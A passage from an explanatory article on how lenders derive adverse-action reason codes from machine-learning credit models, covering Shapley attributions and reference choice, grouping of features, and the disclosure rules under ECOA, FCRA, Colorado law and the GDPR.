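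They simulated credit bureau records in which three hidden factors, including financial stress, produce six groups of characteristics: revolving credit, delinquency, file age, credit seeking, instalment debt and public records. They wrote the formula for default, so they knew every applicant's true risk. In each of five replicates, they trained a model made of many small decision trees on 100,000 records and declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then explained 400 refusals, comparing each with 50 references that had only just passed the cutoff. They changed all the characteristics in a group together and computed exact Shapley values.

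They chose the 50 references in two ways. The first was a random draw from the band. For the second, they took the people in the band who most often ended up in the same tree leaves as the applicant, and so resembled the applicant in the characteristics the model uses.

Switching from random to similar references changed the leading factor for 32% of refused applicants. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the random references but replaced the fitted model with the true formula, the leading factor changed for only 6.8%. The choice of references therefore mattered much more than errors in the model. However, the fitted model was unusually accurate because it had plenty of data from a stable simulated population. A real lender's model might differ more from the truth. Chance in the random draws may also account for some of the 32%.

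The most common change, for 11% of applicants, was from delinquency to revolving credit. Sudjianto and Burakov describe one such applicant in detail, whom they selected because the change was extreme. This person had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The attributions, in log odds, were:

| Characteristics | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
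| Delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| File age | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Credit seeking | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references also used 53% of their limits on average, but only 54% of them had any delinquency, so delinquency stood out. The similar references all had a delinquency but used only 27% of their limits on average, so revolving credit stood out. The same thing happens when Applicant A's reference changes from (0, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 0). Choosing references who resemble an applicant in one way shifts the explanation towards the ways they differ.

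The +0.40 for file age is surprising because the applicant's oldest account was over 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov built in an interaction that makes young files less risky when utilisation is high. The figure is correct for this model, but it does not mean lenders should generally worry about long credit histories.

### A share of the score gap and evidence about default

A factor's share of a score gap is different from what it tells the lender about default. Credit analysts have long measured the latter with the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of how common a value is among defaulters relative to non-defaulters. It gives a utilisation of 85% the same value in a long, clean file as in a short one with recent late payments. Sudjianto and Burakov propose a conditional version for characteristic j,

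W_j(x) = logit P(default | x) − logit P(default | x without j)

where logit means log odds. It is the change in the log odds of default when the lender learns j after everything else in the record. For example, if people with the same other characteristics have a 10% risk, and learning j raises the estimate to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25 and the evidence is ln 2.25 = 0.81.

Suppose the example credit model gives the true risks. Among people with A's utilisation and file age, 80% have no missed payment and a risk of 11.9%, and the other 20% have a risk of 62.2%. Their average risk is 22.0%. Learning that A has missed a payment (D) raises it to 62.2%, which is 1.77 units of evidence. The same calculation gives 1.08 for U and −0.14 for Y. None of these figures depends on an approved reference. Against the reference (1, 0, 0), D's share of the gap is zero, even though D is the strongest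 evidence in A's file.

Conversely, U can account for the whole gap of 2.0 between A and (1, 0, 0) yet add no evidence. This happens if the model uses only U and A's file also includes C, an exact copy of U. Each copy adds zero evidence once the other is known, even though utilisation is informative, so these values need not sum to the evidence in the whole record. Averaging the added evidence over the orders in which the lender could learn the characteristics, as with Shapley values, makes the values sum to that total.

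In the simulation, revolving credit had an average share of 0.42 against the random references but added only 0.19 units of evidence, because delinquency and recent credit applications already reveal much of the same financial stress. For the applicant in the table, it added 1.05 units, while its share was −0.07 or 1.14, depending on the references. Its average share and evidence were closer on 9,443 real records of home equity credit lines released by FICO, at 0.36 and an estimated 0.33, though the true evidence for those records is unknown.

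Conditional evidence could help an analyst judge whether a characteristic with a large share of the score difference is informative about this applicant's risk. In the simulation, the traditional weight of evidence for file age had the correct sign in only 28% of the cases where file age mattered, because the effect depended on utilisation. Sudjianto and Burakov do not propose conditional evidence as a reason for refusal, since the lender has to explain the score difference on which it acted.

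Conditional evidence is harder to obtain than a share of the gap, which needs only the model's outputs. The better of two model-based estimates had typical errors between 0.09 and 0.18. For instalment debt, the error was about as large as the variation among applicants. Lenders also see repayment only on the loans they made. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an earlier policy that approved 69% of applicants, based partly on utilisation and delinquency. Even with exact calculations, using only the approved population overstated the evidence for people the current model declines, by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for delinquency.

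## What a reason code is and what the law requires

A reason code is a short standard statement, usually numbered, of a factor that counted against someone in a decision. In one version of the FICO score, for example, code 1 means "Amount owed on accounts is too high". A US lender refusing Applicant A's loan would send a few statements of this kind, such as "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", rather than the attributions calculated so far.

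Lenders can use attributions to choose reason codes, but a reason code contains less information than an attribution. The code for A's missed payment would omit both the size of the attribution and the reference used to compute it. The code also isn't advice, because A couldn't learn from it that a lower card balance alone would have led to approval.

A reason code is not evidence that the factor causes people to default, or that the lender was right to count it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the US rules on credit notices and publishes official interpretations of them. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires a lender to disclose its actual reasons even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness. The comment's example is "age of automobile".

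### Principal reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to prevent discrimination in lending, and added a right to reasons in 1976. Under section 1691 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a lender that takes "adverse action" against an applicant must give that person a statement of the specific reasons. Adverse action means refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, or declining to lend in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested. It does not include refusing more credit under an existing arrangement to someone who is behind on payments.

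In Regulation B, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The lender can state its reasons in that notice, or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days and then answer any request within 30 days. The reasons must be specific and "indicate the principal reason(s)" for the action. It is not enough to cite internal policies or to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. "Your score of 0.5 was above our cutoff of −0.9" would therefore not comply, even though it truthfully explains A's refusal.

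The duty applies whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. If a lender uses both, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If A had passed the scoring stage and an officer had then read the file and refused the loan, the letter would have to give the factors the officer considered. If A's score had fallen in a grey band that neither approved nor refused the loan, and the officer had then refused it, the reasons would have to come from both stages. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy.

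Neither the statute nor Regulation B defines "principal" by a formula or threshold, so most of its meaning comes from the official interpretations. The interpretations require the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and they forbid leaving out any principal reason. They set no fixed number of reasons, but advise that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

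A reason must be a factor that the lender actually scored, which rules out some of the attributions described earlier. Conditional Shapley values attributed part of A's score to W, a recent application for another card, even though W is not an input to the model. The lender could not properly give W as a reason, however closely W tracks utilisation.

### Selecting the principal reasons

The interpretations allow various methods for selecting reasons and describe two. In both, the lender reports the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average. The average can be taken over all applicants, or over those whose total scores were at or slightly above the minimum passing score. The lender can also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either method.

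Both methods are easy to apply to an additive model. Suppose the lender had used the earlier surrogate, −3.08 + 1.9D + 1.2U + 0.5Y, as its actual scoring formula, with the same cutoff of −0.9. Higher points mean more risk, so the reasons are the factors on which A is furthest above the average:

| Factor | A's points | A minus the average of all applicants | A minus the average of approved applicants within half a point of the cutoff |
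|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.9 | 1.52 | 1.01 |
| U | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Y | 0 | −0.15 | −0.27 |

Both methods rank the missed payment first and utilisation second. A's older credit file counted in A's favour, so it cannot be a reason for the refusal.

These methods assume that each factor has its own points, but the original credit model has an interaction between D and U, and the interpretations give no rule for dividing points that belong to a pair of factors. They also do not define "substantially similar". A lender's method has to resemble only one of the two methods, and the two can give different results, so the law allows different lists of reasons for the same refusal.

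However, this doesn't let a lender choose any comparison it likes. Sundararajan and Najmi suggested a reference that shares the applicant's unchangeable features, and with it, utilisation could be the only reason given to A. But the missed payment ranks first under both of the CFPB's methods, and nothing in the interpretations allows a lender to omit a principal reason because the applicant can't change it, so a letter that mentioned only utilisation would probably break the rule.

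### How specific a reason has to be

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered this question in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC)* (1983). Terry Fischl had applied to finance $12,000 of the price of a BMW. GMAC thought Fischl's credit history was too short and saw no record of sustained monthly payments as large as the new loan would require. Its rejection letter gave "credit references are insufficient" as the only reason.

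The court held that this was misleading, "or at best excessively vague". A GMAC employee had acknowledged at trial that the phrase could cover many things. Fischl could not tell from it what to improve, and had no opportunity to correct errors. The credit report wrongly listed one of Fischl's two current jobs as past employment, but GMAC did not tell Fischl in its letter that it had used a report.

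The court relied on the Senate report on the 1976 amendments, which gives several purposes for the duty. Lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, refused applicants can learn where their credit is deficient, and they get a chance to correct mistakes. The official interpretations may not serve the second purpose well, because they do not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

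This is still compatible with *Fischl* if the test is whether the phrase identifies the factor the lender used. "Length of residence" identifies the factor, even though it doesn't say whether the residence was too short or too long. "Credit references are insufficient" could have meant too few references, the wrong kind, or, as in Fischl's case, a short history of small payments.

Regulation B's first sample form, C-1, lists 23 reasons and a space for others. Under the official comments in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, lenders should not tick the closest reason if it is not the factor they used. Applicant A's missed payment fits the entry for delinquent credit obligations, but no entry describes a high card balance relative to the limit. The closest is "Excessive obligations in relation to income", which would be false because the credit model has no input for income. The lender should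 instead write something like "card balance in relation to credit limit" in the space for other reasons.

Form C-3 is a sample letter for lenders that use credit scoring. It gives the reasons why the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants". The reasons therefore depend on a comparison, but the letter does not identify which applicants the lender used for it.

### Key factors in a credit score

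Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a lender that refuses an applicant partly or wholly because of information in a credit report has a separate duty to name the agency that supplied the report (U.S. Code, section 1681m, 2022). It must also tell the applicant how to get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score, the range of possible scores, and the "key factors" that lowered the applicant's score.

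Section 1681g of the U.S. Code defines key factors as all relevant elements or reasons "adversely affecting the credit score for the particular individual", in order of their effect on the score. The list can contain at most four factors, but if the number of recent enquiries about the person's credit report is a key factor, the list must include it even as a fifth. Regulation B has no equivalent rule about the order of principal reasons.

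The key factors behind a credit score can differ from the principal reasons for a lender's decision. Suppose a lender buys a credit score from an agency and finds it acceptable, but refuses the applicant because of a low income. The key factor in the score might be a high card balance, but the principal reason for the refusal is income. Under the CFPB's interpretations, a list of key factors therefore does not satisfy ECOA. Even people with excellent scores have key factors. On its help page *What are Key Score Factors?*, the bank Regions tells customers with FICO scores in the mid-700s or higher that their key factors represent only marginal areas.

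The FCRA also covers more kinds of decision. Its definition of adverse action includes unfavourable decisions about insurance and employment, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*.

### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars about reasons for refusals, Circular 2022-03 on decisions based on complex algorithms and Circular 2023-03 on the proper use of the sample forms. The withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B, neither of which exempts complex models from the duty to give specific reasons. The official comments on the forms still contain the warning against ticking the closest reason.

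The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July. The agency's summary, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Final Rule* (2026), lists changes on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special purpose credit programs, but does not mention notices or reasons. The official interpretations on selecting and describing reasons had the same wording in August 2026 as before.

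The amendment may still make a notice less useful as a check on discrimination. A policy has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not the lender intended it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), reports that the rule removes every reference to disparate impact, and that courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule guts the agency's enforcement of fair lending law. A refused applicant who learns from a notice that the lender counted a factor closely linked to race now has less reason to expect the CFPB to act, unless there is evidence that the lender intended to discriminate.

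Other federal regulators have paid more attention to AI in lending. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. It also reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. These steps may lead supervisors to examine refusals more closely, but a lender's duty to give reasons still comes from the statutes and Regulation B.

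According to PYMNTS, someone refused because of their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained it. Under section 1681m, if a consumer reporting agency supplied the history, the lender must name the agency, and the applicant can dispute the record there. If a landlord supplied it directly, the lender only has to disclose the nature of the information, and only if the applicant asks in writing within 60 days. ECOA requires the lender to give specific reasons in both cases.

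### Colorado: the role of the system

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires something different from a list of reasons. It applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in lending, employment, housing, insurance and several other areas. According to the National Law Review (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it replaces a broader AI law that the state passed in 2024.

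The law covers technology that processes personal data to produce scores, recommendations or other outputs, if the output materially influences a consequential decision. The technology does not have to use machine learning. The three-feature credit model would probably qualify, because its score determines whether the lender approves a loan.

Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the lender must give the consumer a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. Consumers can ask to correct inaccurate data, though not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for a human to review the decision, as far as commercially reasonable.

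The Colorado law requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output. The required notice to the consumer need not include those factors. A refused credit applicant still gets reasons under ECOA, but the Colorado law alone would not require an employer to tell a rejected job candidate which factors counted most.

An ECOA notice can satisfy the Colorado requirements only if it contains all the required information. A letter based on form C-3 would nearly meet the requirement to describe the system's role, since it tells applicants that a scoring system assigned numerical values to their information. But it would not explain how to request a human review or the version of the system. Lenders can add a brief statement and instructions to the federal notice instead of sending a second letter.

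The law requires the state's attorney general to adopt rules on these disclosures by 1 January 2027, so some details are not yet settled. A lender can withhold trade secrets if it tells the consumer it has done so. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, whereas under ECOA applicants such as Fischl can sue the lender themselves.

### The European Union: the procedure actually applied

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what this means in its judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

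A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that CK's credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must allow her to understand which of her personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company cannot avoid the duty by arguing that its system is too complicated to explain.

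The court suggested that an explanation could tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. For example, the lender could tell Applicant A that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment, or with a card balance below half the limit. A list of Shapley values would not provide this information.

The right is meant to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. A company that regards part of the explanation as a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

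Unlike ECOA's, this right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but an earlier case, SCHUFA (2023), made that category fairly broad. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A credit agency can therefore owe the customer the explanation even when another company made the refusal.

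Two newer EU laws also cover explanations. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to an explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, including its logic, and to a human review. Article 86 of the AI Act of 2024 covers explanations of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which the article depends.

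### What Applicant A would learn under each law

| Law | What A would learn |
|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | The principal reasons: a recent missed payment, and the card balance in relation to the limit |
| FCRA, if the score came from a credit reporting agency | The score of 0.5, the possible range from −3.0 to 1.0, and the key factors in order of effect |
| Colorado's law, from 2027 | That the lender used a scoring system to refuse the loan, and how to get details of the system, correct data and request a human review |
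| GDPR, if it applied to A | How the lender used A's three answers to reach the result, for example which changes would have led to approval |

The laws treat the age of A's credit file differently. A US lender cannot give it as a reason, because having an older file counted in A's favour. Under the CJEU's interpretation, A should be able to tell that the lender used it. In Colorado, A could find out by asking what types of data the system used. If the lender had wrongly recorded a young file as an old one, or the reverse, A might not discover the mistake from the principal reasons alone.

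## How reason codes are generated from a machine learning model

US law requires a lender to give its principal reasons for refusing credit, but leaves the method of finding them largely open. For decades, lenders have used additive scorecards, which give separate points for each factor and make the reasons easy to calculate. Most procedures for machine learning models try to calculate the reasons without these separate points.

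### Points lost on a scorecard

A scorecard awards points for each characteristic and adds them up. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the developer of a conventional scorecard divides the values of each characteristic into categories, calculates the weight of evidence for each category, and multiplies it by a regression coefficient. To find the reasons for an example consumer's score, *Credit Score Reason Codes*, a guide on Credit.com, subtracts the points the consumer received for each characteristic from the maximum available. The characteristic with the largest difference is the first reason.

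The formula −3.08 + 1.9D + 1.2U + 0.5Y, which served earlier as a surrogate, becomes such a scorecard if the lender awards 100 points per unit of log odds and gives more points to safer applicants. Applicant A would get:

| Characteristic | Points available | A's points | Lost against the maximum | Below the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recent missed payment | 190 | 0 | 190 | 152 |
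| Low utilisation | 120 | 0 | 120 | 72 |
| Older credit file | 50 | 50 | 0 | −15 |

Both comparisons put the missed payment first and utilisation second, but the order can differ between them when a fault is common. If 80% of applicants had high utilisation, the average score for utilisation would be only 24 points. Someone with high utilisation and a young file would be 24 points below average on utilisation and 35 below on file age, so file age would come first. Against the maximum, the same person would lose 120 points on utilisation and 50 on file age, so utilisation would come first.

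Some lenders prefer the maximum because it stays the same when they move the cutoff, according to the *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, drew up with a group of banks. The maximum also explains why people with excellent scores receive codes, since they are generally just short of the full points for something, according to myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*

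Nair and colleagues object to the categories themselves. Two applicants on either side of a boundary differ by the same number of points however close their values are, which is hard to justify to the applicant who gets fewer points. Tree-based models have the same problem, although the jumps in score are usually smaller when a model combines many trees.

Replacing a scorecard with a machine learning model can improve predictions of default. In *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring*, Wang, Lesner and colleagues (2020) found that a tree model in which each feature could move predicted risk in only one direction outperformed a scorecard by 7% on a standard measure of how well scores separate defaulters from other borrowers. But such a model doesn't assign points to features, so reason codes can't be generated by subtracting points. Hand and Yu (2009), in *Justifying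 adverse actions with new scorecard technologies*, consider the supposed difficulty of explaining flexible models a misunderstanding that arises because standard models happen to be sums. An analyst can still compare the model's outputs for different records and use attributions instead of points.

### From a score to attributions

Practice varies between lenders, but a typical procedure has eight steps:

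1. Choose the output to explain and the reference.
2. Compute an attribution for each feature.
3. Group related features.
4. Keep the groups that counted against the applicant.
5. Rank them and select the top few.
6. Translate these into standard wording.
7. Check that the wording has the right direction and treats missing data correctly.
8. Record the result.

Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo demonstrate the main steps on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. Their neural network predicts default from ten features, six of which they constrained so that, for example, more late payments could never lower the predicted risk. The constraints did not hurt accuracy. On unseen customers, the network ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for an unconstrained network. The example lender declines anyone whose predicted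 probability of default exceeds 25%.

The explanation uses differences in log odds because the model is likely to have a simpler form on that scale. The choice matters little for Applicant A. The missed payment accounts for 57% of the gap in log odds, and 55% of the gap in probability, between Applicant A and someone with no missed payment, low utilisation and an older file. But if the lender explained the decision itself, the missed payment and high utilisation would each account for exactly half, because the lender refuses only people with both.

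Nair and colleagues compare two declined applicants, B and C, with an artificial reference customer at the 75th percentile of each feature. The reference customer's default probability is 1.6%, B's is 29.4%, and C's is 85.8%. B's log odds are 3.24 above the reference's but only 0.22 above the cutoff, so the attributions mostly explain why B is riskier than a very safe customer, not why B narrowly missed approval. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cutoff, since a lender's notice has to give the reasons it refused someone instead of approving them. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, and the choice of reference can change which reason ranks first.

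They compute the attributions with Baseline Shapley values, which require 1,024 runs of the model for ten features. They reject LIME here because its linear model may not fit well at both the declined record and a distant approved one. FinRegLab reports that lenders often use a version of TreeSHAP for boosted trees and Integrated Gradients for neural networks. All these methods give one number per feature, which hides interactions between features.

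B's longest-held account was much newer than the reference's, and this accounted for 59.5% of the gap. Another 31.2% came from three credit enquiries (lenders' requests for B's credit report) in the past 12 months. B also had four credit card enquiries in the past 24 months, but these accounted for only 5.7%. Nair and colleagues suspect that this low figure is partly an artefact, because the two counts of enquiries are highly correlated and the model could have divided the weight between them in many ways.

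### Grouping related features

Correlated features also crowd out other reasons. In an example from FinRegLab, an applicant's four largest attributions are all for late payments on bank cards or retail cards over the last 30 or 90 days, so a notice with four reasons would list only those. If the lender adds these attributions together, late card payments become one reason with a total of 0.7, and the notice can also list high utilisation (0.2), unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1).

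Someone has to decide which features to group. FinRegLab suggests starting with features that the developers derived from the same underlying quantity, such as the average and maximum card balance. Some lenders also look for correlated features, but correlation alone does not justify grouping them. Debt and income might be correlated, for example, but an applicant who wanted to correct a mistake would have to check different records for each. Grouping always hides which feature in the group affected the decision.

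The most common approach, according to FinRegLab, is to compute attributions for single features and then add them up. Nair and colleagues instead treat each group as one feature and swap in all its values at once. This keeps the applicant's balance measures, for instance, consistent with one another. The table compares the two approaches, in log odds:

| Group (number of features) | B: single values added up | B: grouped | C: single values added up | C: grouped |
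|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit age (1) | 1.928 | 1.925 | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Enquiries (2) | 1.196 | 1.173 | 0 | 0 |
| Past-due accounts and amounts (3) | 0 | 0 | 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Balances (2) | 0.104 | 0.126 | −0.173 | −0.328 |
| Utilisation (2) | 0.013 | 0.018 | −0.025 | −0.018 |

Grouping matters most for C. Before grouping, the number of accounts at least 30 days late had C's largest attribution, at 31.3% of the gap, followed closely by credit age at 26.5%. When Nair and colleagues grouped the three past-due features, the group accounted for 75.7% of the gap and was clearly the leading reason. Credit age accounted for 30.2%, and favourable balances offset part of the total.

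The past-due group's value of 4.476 is slightly less than 4.546, the sum of its members' separate values. To see why, suppose a lender treats late card payments and late loan payments as separate features, and adds 1.2 to the score of anyone who has both and also has high utilisation. Against a reference with none of these, each of the three features gets a third of the 1.2, or 0.4, so the two late-payment features total 0.8. If the lender treats late payments as one group, the 1.2 is split equally between that group and utilisation, and each gets 0.6.

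The difference can change the order of the reasons. Suppose high utilisation also adds 0.1 by itself. Adding up the single-feature values puts late payments ahead by 0.8 to 0.5, but grouping the features first puts utilisation ahead by 0.7 to 0.6. The totals differ only if the model has an effect that depends on at least three features, with two or more inside one group and at least one outside it. The only interaction in the three-feature credit model is between D and U, so grouping its features would not change the totals.

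FinRegLab considers it valid to add up Shapley values within a group. The totals still account for the whole gap, but a reason's share of a joint effect then depends on how many features the developers used to measure that reason. Treating the group as one feature avoids this and seems the better basis for a reason code. It requires a separate calculation because, as Sudjianto and Burakov point out, one generally cannot recover group values from single-feature TreeSHAP output. Some lenders have begun to use Owen values, which divide the gap among the groups and then divide each group's share among its members.

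### Choosing and ranking the reasons

The lender then discards the groups that counted in the applicant's favour, such as C's balances. Discarding a group can hide a small adverse effect within it. For example, C's average card balance raised the score by 0.028, but C's total balance lowered it by 0.201.

Next the lender ranks what is left and decides how many reasons to give. All four of B's non-zero groups counted against B, so a lender that always gave four reasons would include utilisation, which accounted for 0.5% of the gap. A notice listing both credit age and utilisation would not show that credit age counted about a hundred times as much. Nair and colleagues instead name only credit age and enquiries. A lender can set a minimum share for a reason, but the law does not specify one.

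Ranking by Shapley value can also leave out a factor whose correction would help the applicant most. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high utilisation raise the log odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise them by 3 and enquiries by 2.5, each independently. The short history and high utilisation each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the utilisation figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

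A lender could rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, but that rule can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so both would drop off the list. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes sometimes count against Shapley rankings, but they do not propose a replacement. Their example is harmless when there is room for four reasons, but a model with many features can easily have more than four substantial ones. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure.

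### Turning a feature into a sentence

A lender usually prepares a table that assigns each feature to at most one reason and each reason to a standard statement. Score developers supply their own statements. For example, code 3 in VantageScore's *ReasonCode* means "Average time since accounts opened is too recent" and comes with a longer explanation for consumers. FICO advises lenders to consult both FICO and their lawyers before changing the wording of its codes.

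The attribution does not determine how detailed the statement should be. FinRegLab compares "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" with "recent delinquencies on credit accounts". The narrower phrase makes it easier to spot a mistake. It may also lead some people to prioritize their mortgage over other debts, even if a serious delinquency on another debt would hurt the score about as much.

A group's attribution may not show which field the reason code should name. For the applicant whose leading factor changed to revolving credit in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the attribution covered the balance, limit and utilisation together, so it could have reflected a high balance, a low limit or both. The lender has to check the records to find out which. This applicant's limit was close to the average for similar approved applicants, but the balance was about twice theirs, which points to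 high utilisation.

Most standard statements also imply a direction, such as "too high" or "too few", but a positive attribution does not show whether the feature's value was too high or too low. FinRegLab notes that models often treat both low and high credit usage as riskier than moderate usage, so "credit usage too high" would be false for someone whose usage was too low. Lenders can check for this by plotting the model's output against each feature, but a plot of the average trend can miss exceptions. In one of Sudjianto and Burakov's comparisons, file age counted against the same applicant, who had a 24-year-old account. A table that always translated file age as "credit history too short" would have produced a false reason.

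Some lenders prevent these cases by constraining the model, as Nair and colleagues did with six of their features. FinRegLab warns that a constraint can make the model less accurate if the true relationship is U-shaped. The online lender Upstart describes a different solution in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. It says it calculates a "directionality score", which measures how well a statement such as "balances too high" fits the applicant's own values, and chooses another statement if the fit is poor.

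Missing data needs separate wording too. Upstart says that if an applicant has not reported savings and the model counts this against them, the notice cites a lack of information about savings rather than the savings themselves. This matters to applicants who have savings but left the question blank. The company also described plans to have a language model draft statements for groups of features and a person review each one before use.

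Finally, the lender should record enough to repeat the calculation, including the applicant's data, the version of the model, the reference records, the groups and the attributions. The reference records themselves are needed because the rule for choosing them may select different records if the model is retrained. Sudjianto and Burakov retrained their model with different software and found that only 78% to 82% of the original passing references would pass under one of the new models, although the leading reason stayed the same for at least 94% of applicants when they kept the references fixed. FinRegLab adds that a sudden change in how often each reason appears can reveal a change in the applicants or in the model's performance. It also describes tests of whether improving the features behind a stated reason lowers the predicted risk.

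### Reasons from a surrogate

An alternative is to fit a simple additive model, called a surrogate, and use its points to choose the reason codes. This works fairly well for Applicant A. Compared with a person who has none of the three risk factors, Applicant A gets 1.9 points from the surrogate for the missed payment and 1.2 for utilisation. The order is right, although the two sum to 3.1 and the true gap is 3.5. FinRegLab reports that some companies tried this method early on. It now advises against the method because a surrogate cannot accurately measure how much each feature matters in the original model.

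In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, a paper for the 2021 credit scoring conference in Edinburgh, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues at the credit bureau Equifax compared the reasons generated from two models on US credit files. One model was NeuroDecision, Equifax's own constrained neural network, and the other was a logistic regression they built on the same 30 features. They generated each model's reasons from the points lost against the maximum. The two lists of reasons differed for 95% of consumers. For one consumer, the network's main reason was the number of debts in collection, while the regression's main reason was card utilisation, which was not among the network's top four.

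This is good evidence against that regression, but the 95% overstates how badly it misled people, because it counts any difference in the content or order of the lists. For another consumer, the network's list begins with "30 Days Delinquency Occurrences" and the regression's ends with "Number of Accounts 30 Days Delinquent". McBurnett and colleagues say the two lists have nothing in common, but a lender that grouped its features would probably treat these as one reason. The researchers also seem to have fitted the regression to actual defaults and not to the network's scores, so a true surrogate might have done better.

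McBurnett and colleagues then compared NeuroDecision with an unconstrained network on subprime car loans, using the same 56 features. The reasons differed in content or order 99.79% of the time, but both sets could be correct because they explain different models. For example, the unconstrained network gave a better score to people with larger past-due amounts. McBurnett and colleagues call such results illogical, and a lender might well refuse to use such a model, but an explanation that describes this behaviour is still accurate.

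SHAP values depend on the reference used to calculate them. Suppose a consumer scores 600, where higher is better. If the reference is the average score of 675, the SHAP values sum to −75, and some may be positive. If the reference has the best value for every feature and scores 850, they sum to −250. With this second reference, no SHAP value can be positive in a model where increasing a given feature can only raise the score or only lower it, so the values resemble points lost on a scorecard.

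Without that constraint, the "best" values may not produce the best score. McBurnett and colleagues show this with a boosted tree model of personal loans from a European lender. They set every feature to the end of its range that should have been safest, and the model gave a score of 964, but some real consumers scored higher. The tree model was hardly more accurate than NeuroDecision on these data. Their Gini coefficients, which measure how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, were 0.424 and 0.421 respectively.

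McBurnett and colleagues also argue that an explanation should use only the individual consumer's data, which would rule out comparisons with an average. This requirement is stricter than the US rules, since the official interpretations of Regulation B describe such comparisons.

### Reasons from tree leaves

A boosted tree model scores an applicant by adding up the values of the leaves that the applicant's record reaches, one in each tree. Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, uses these values to explain the gap between the scores of a declined applicant and an approved one. If both applicants reach the same leaf in a tree, that tree adds nothing to the gap. If they reach different leaves, the method assigns the whole difference in leaf values to the feature at the split where their paths separate. Adding up these differences by feature gives a table that accounts for the entire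 gap.

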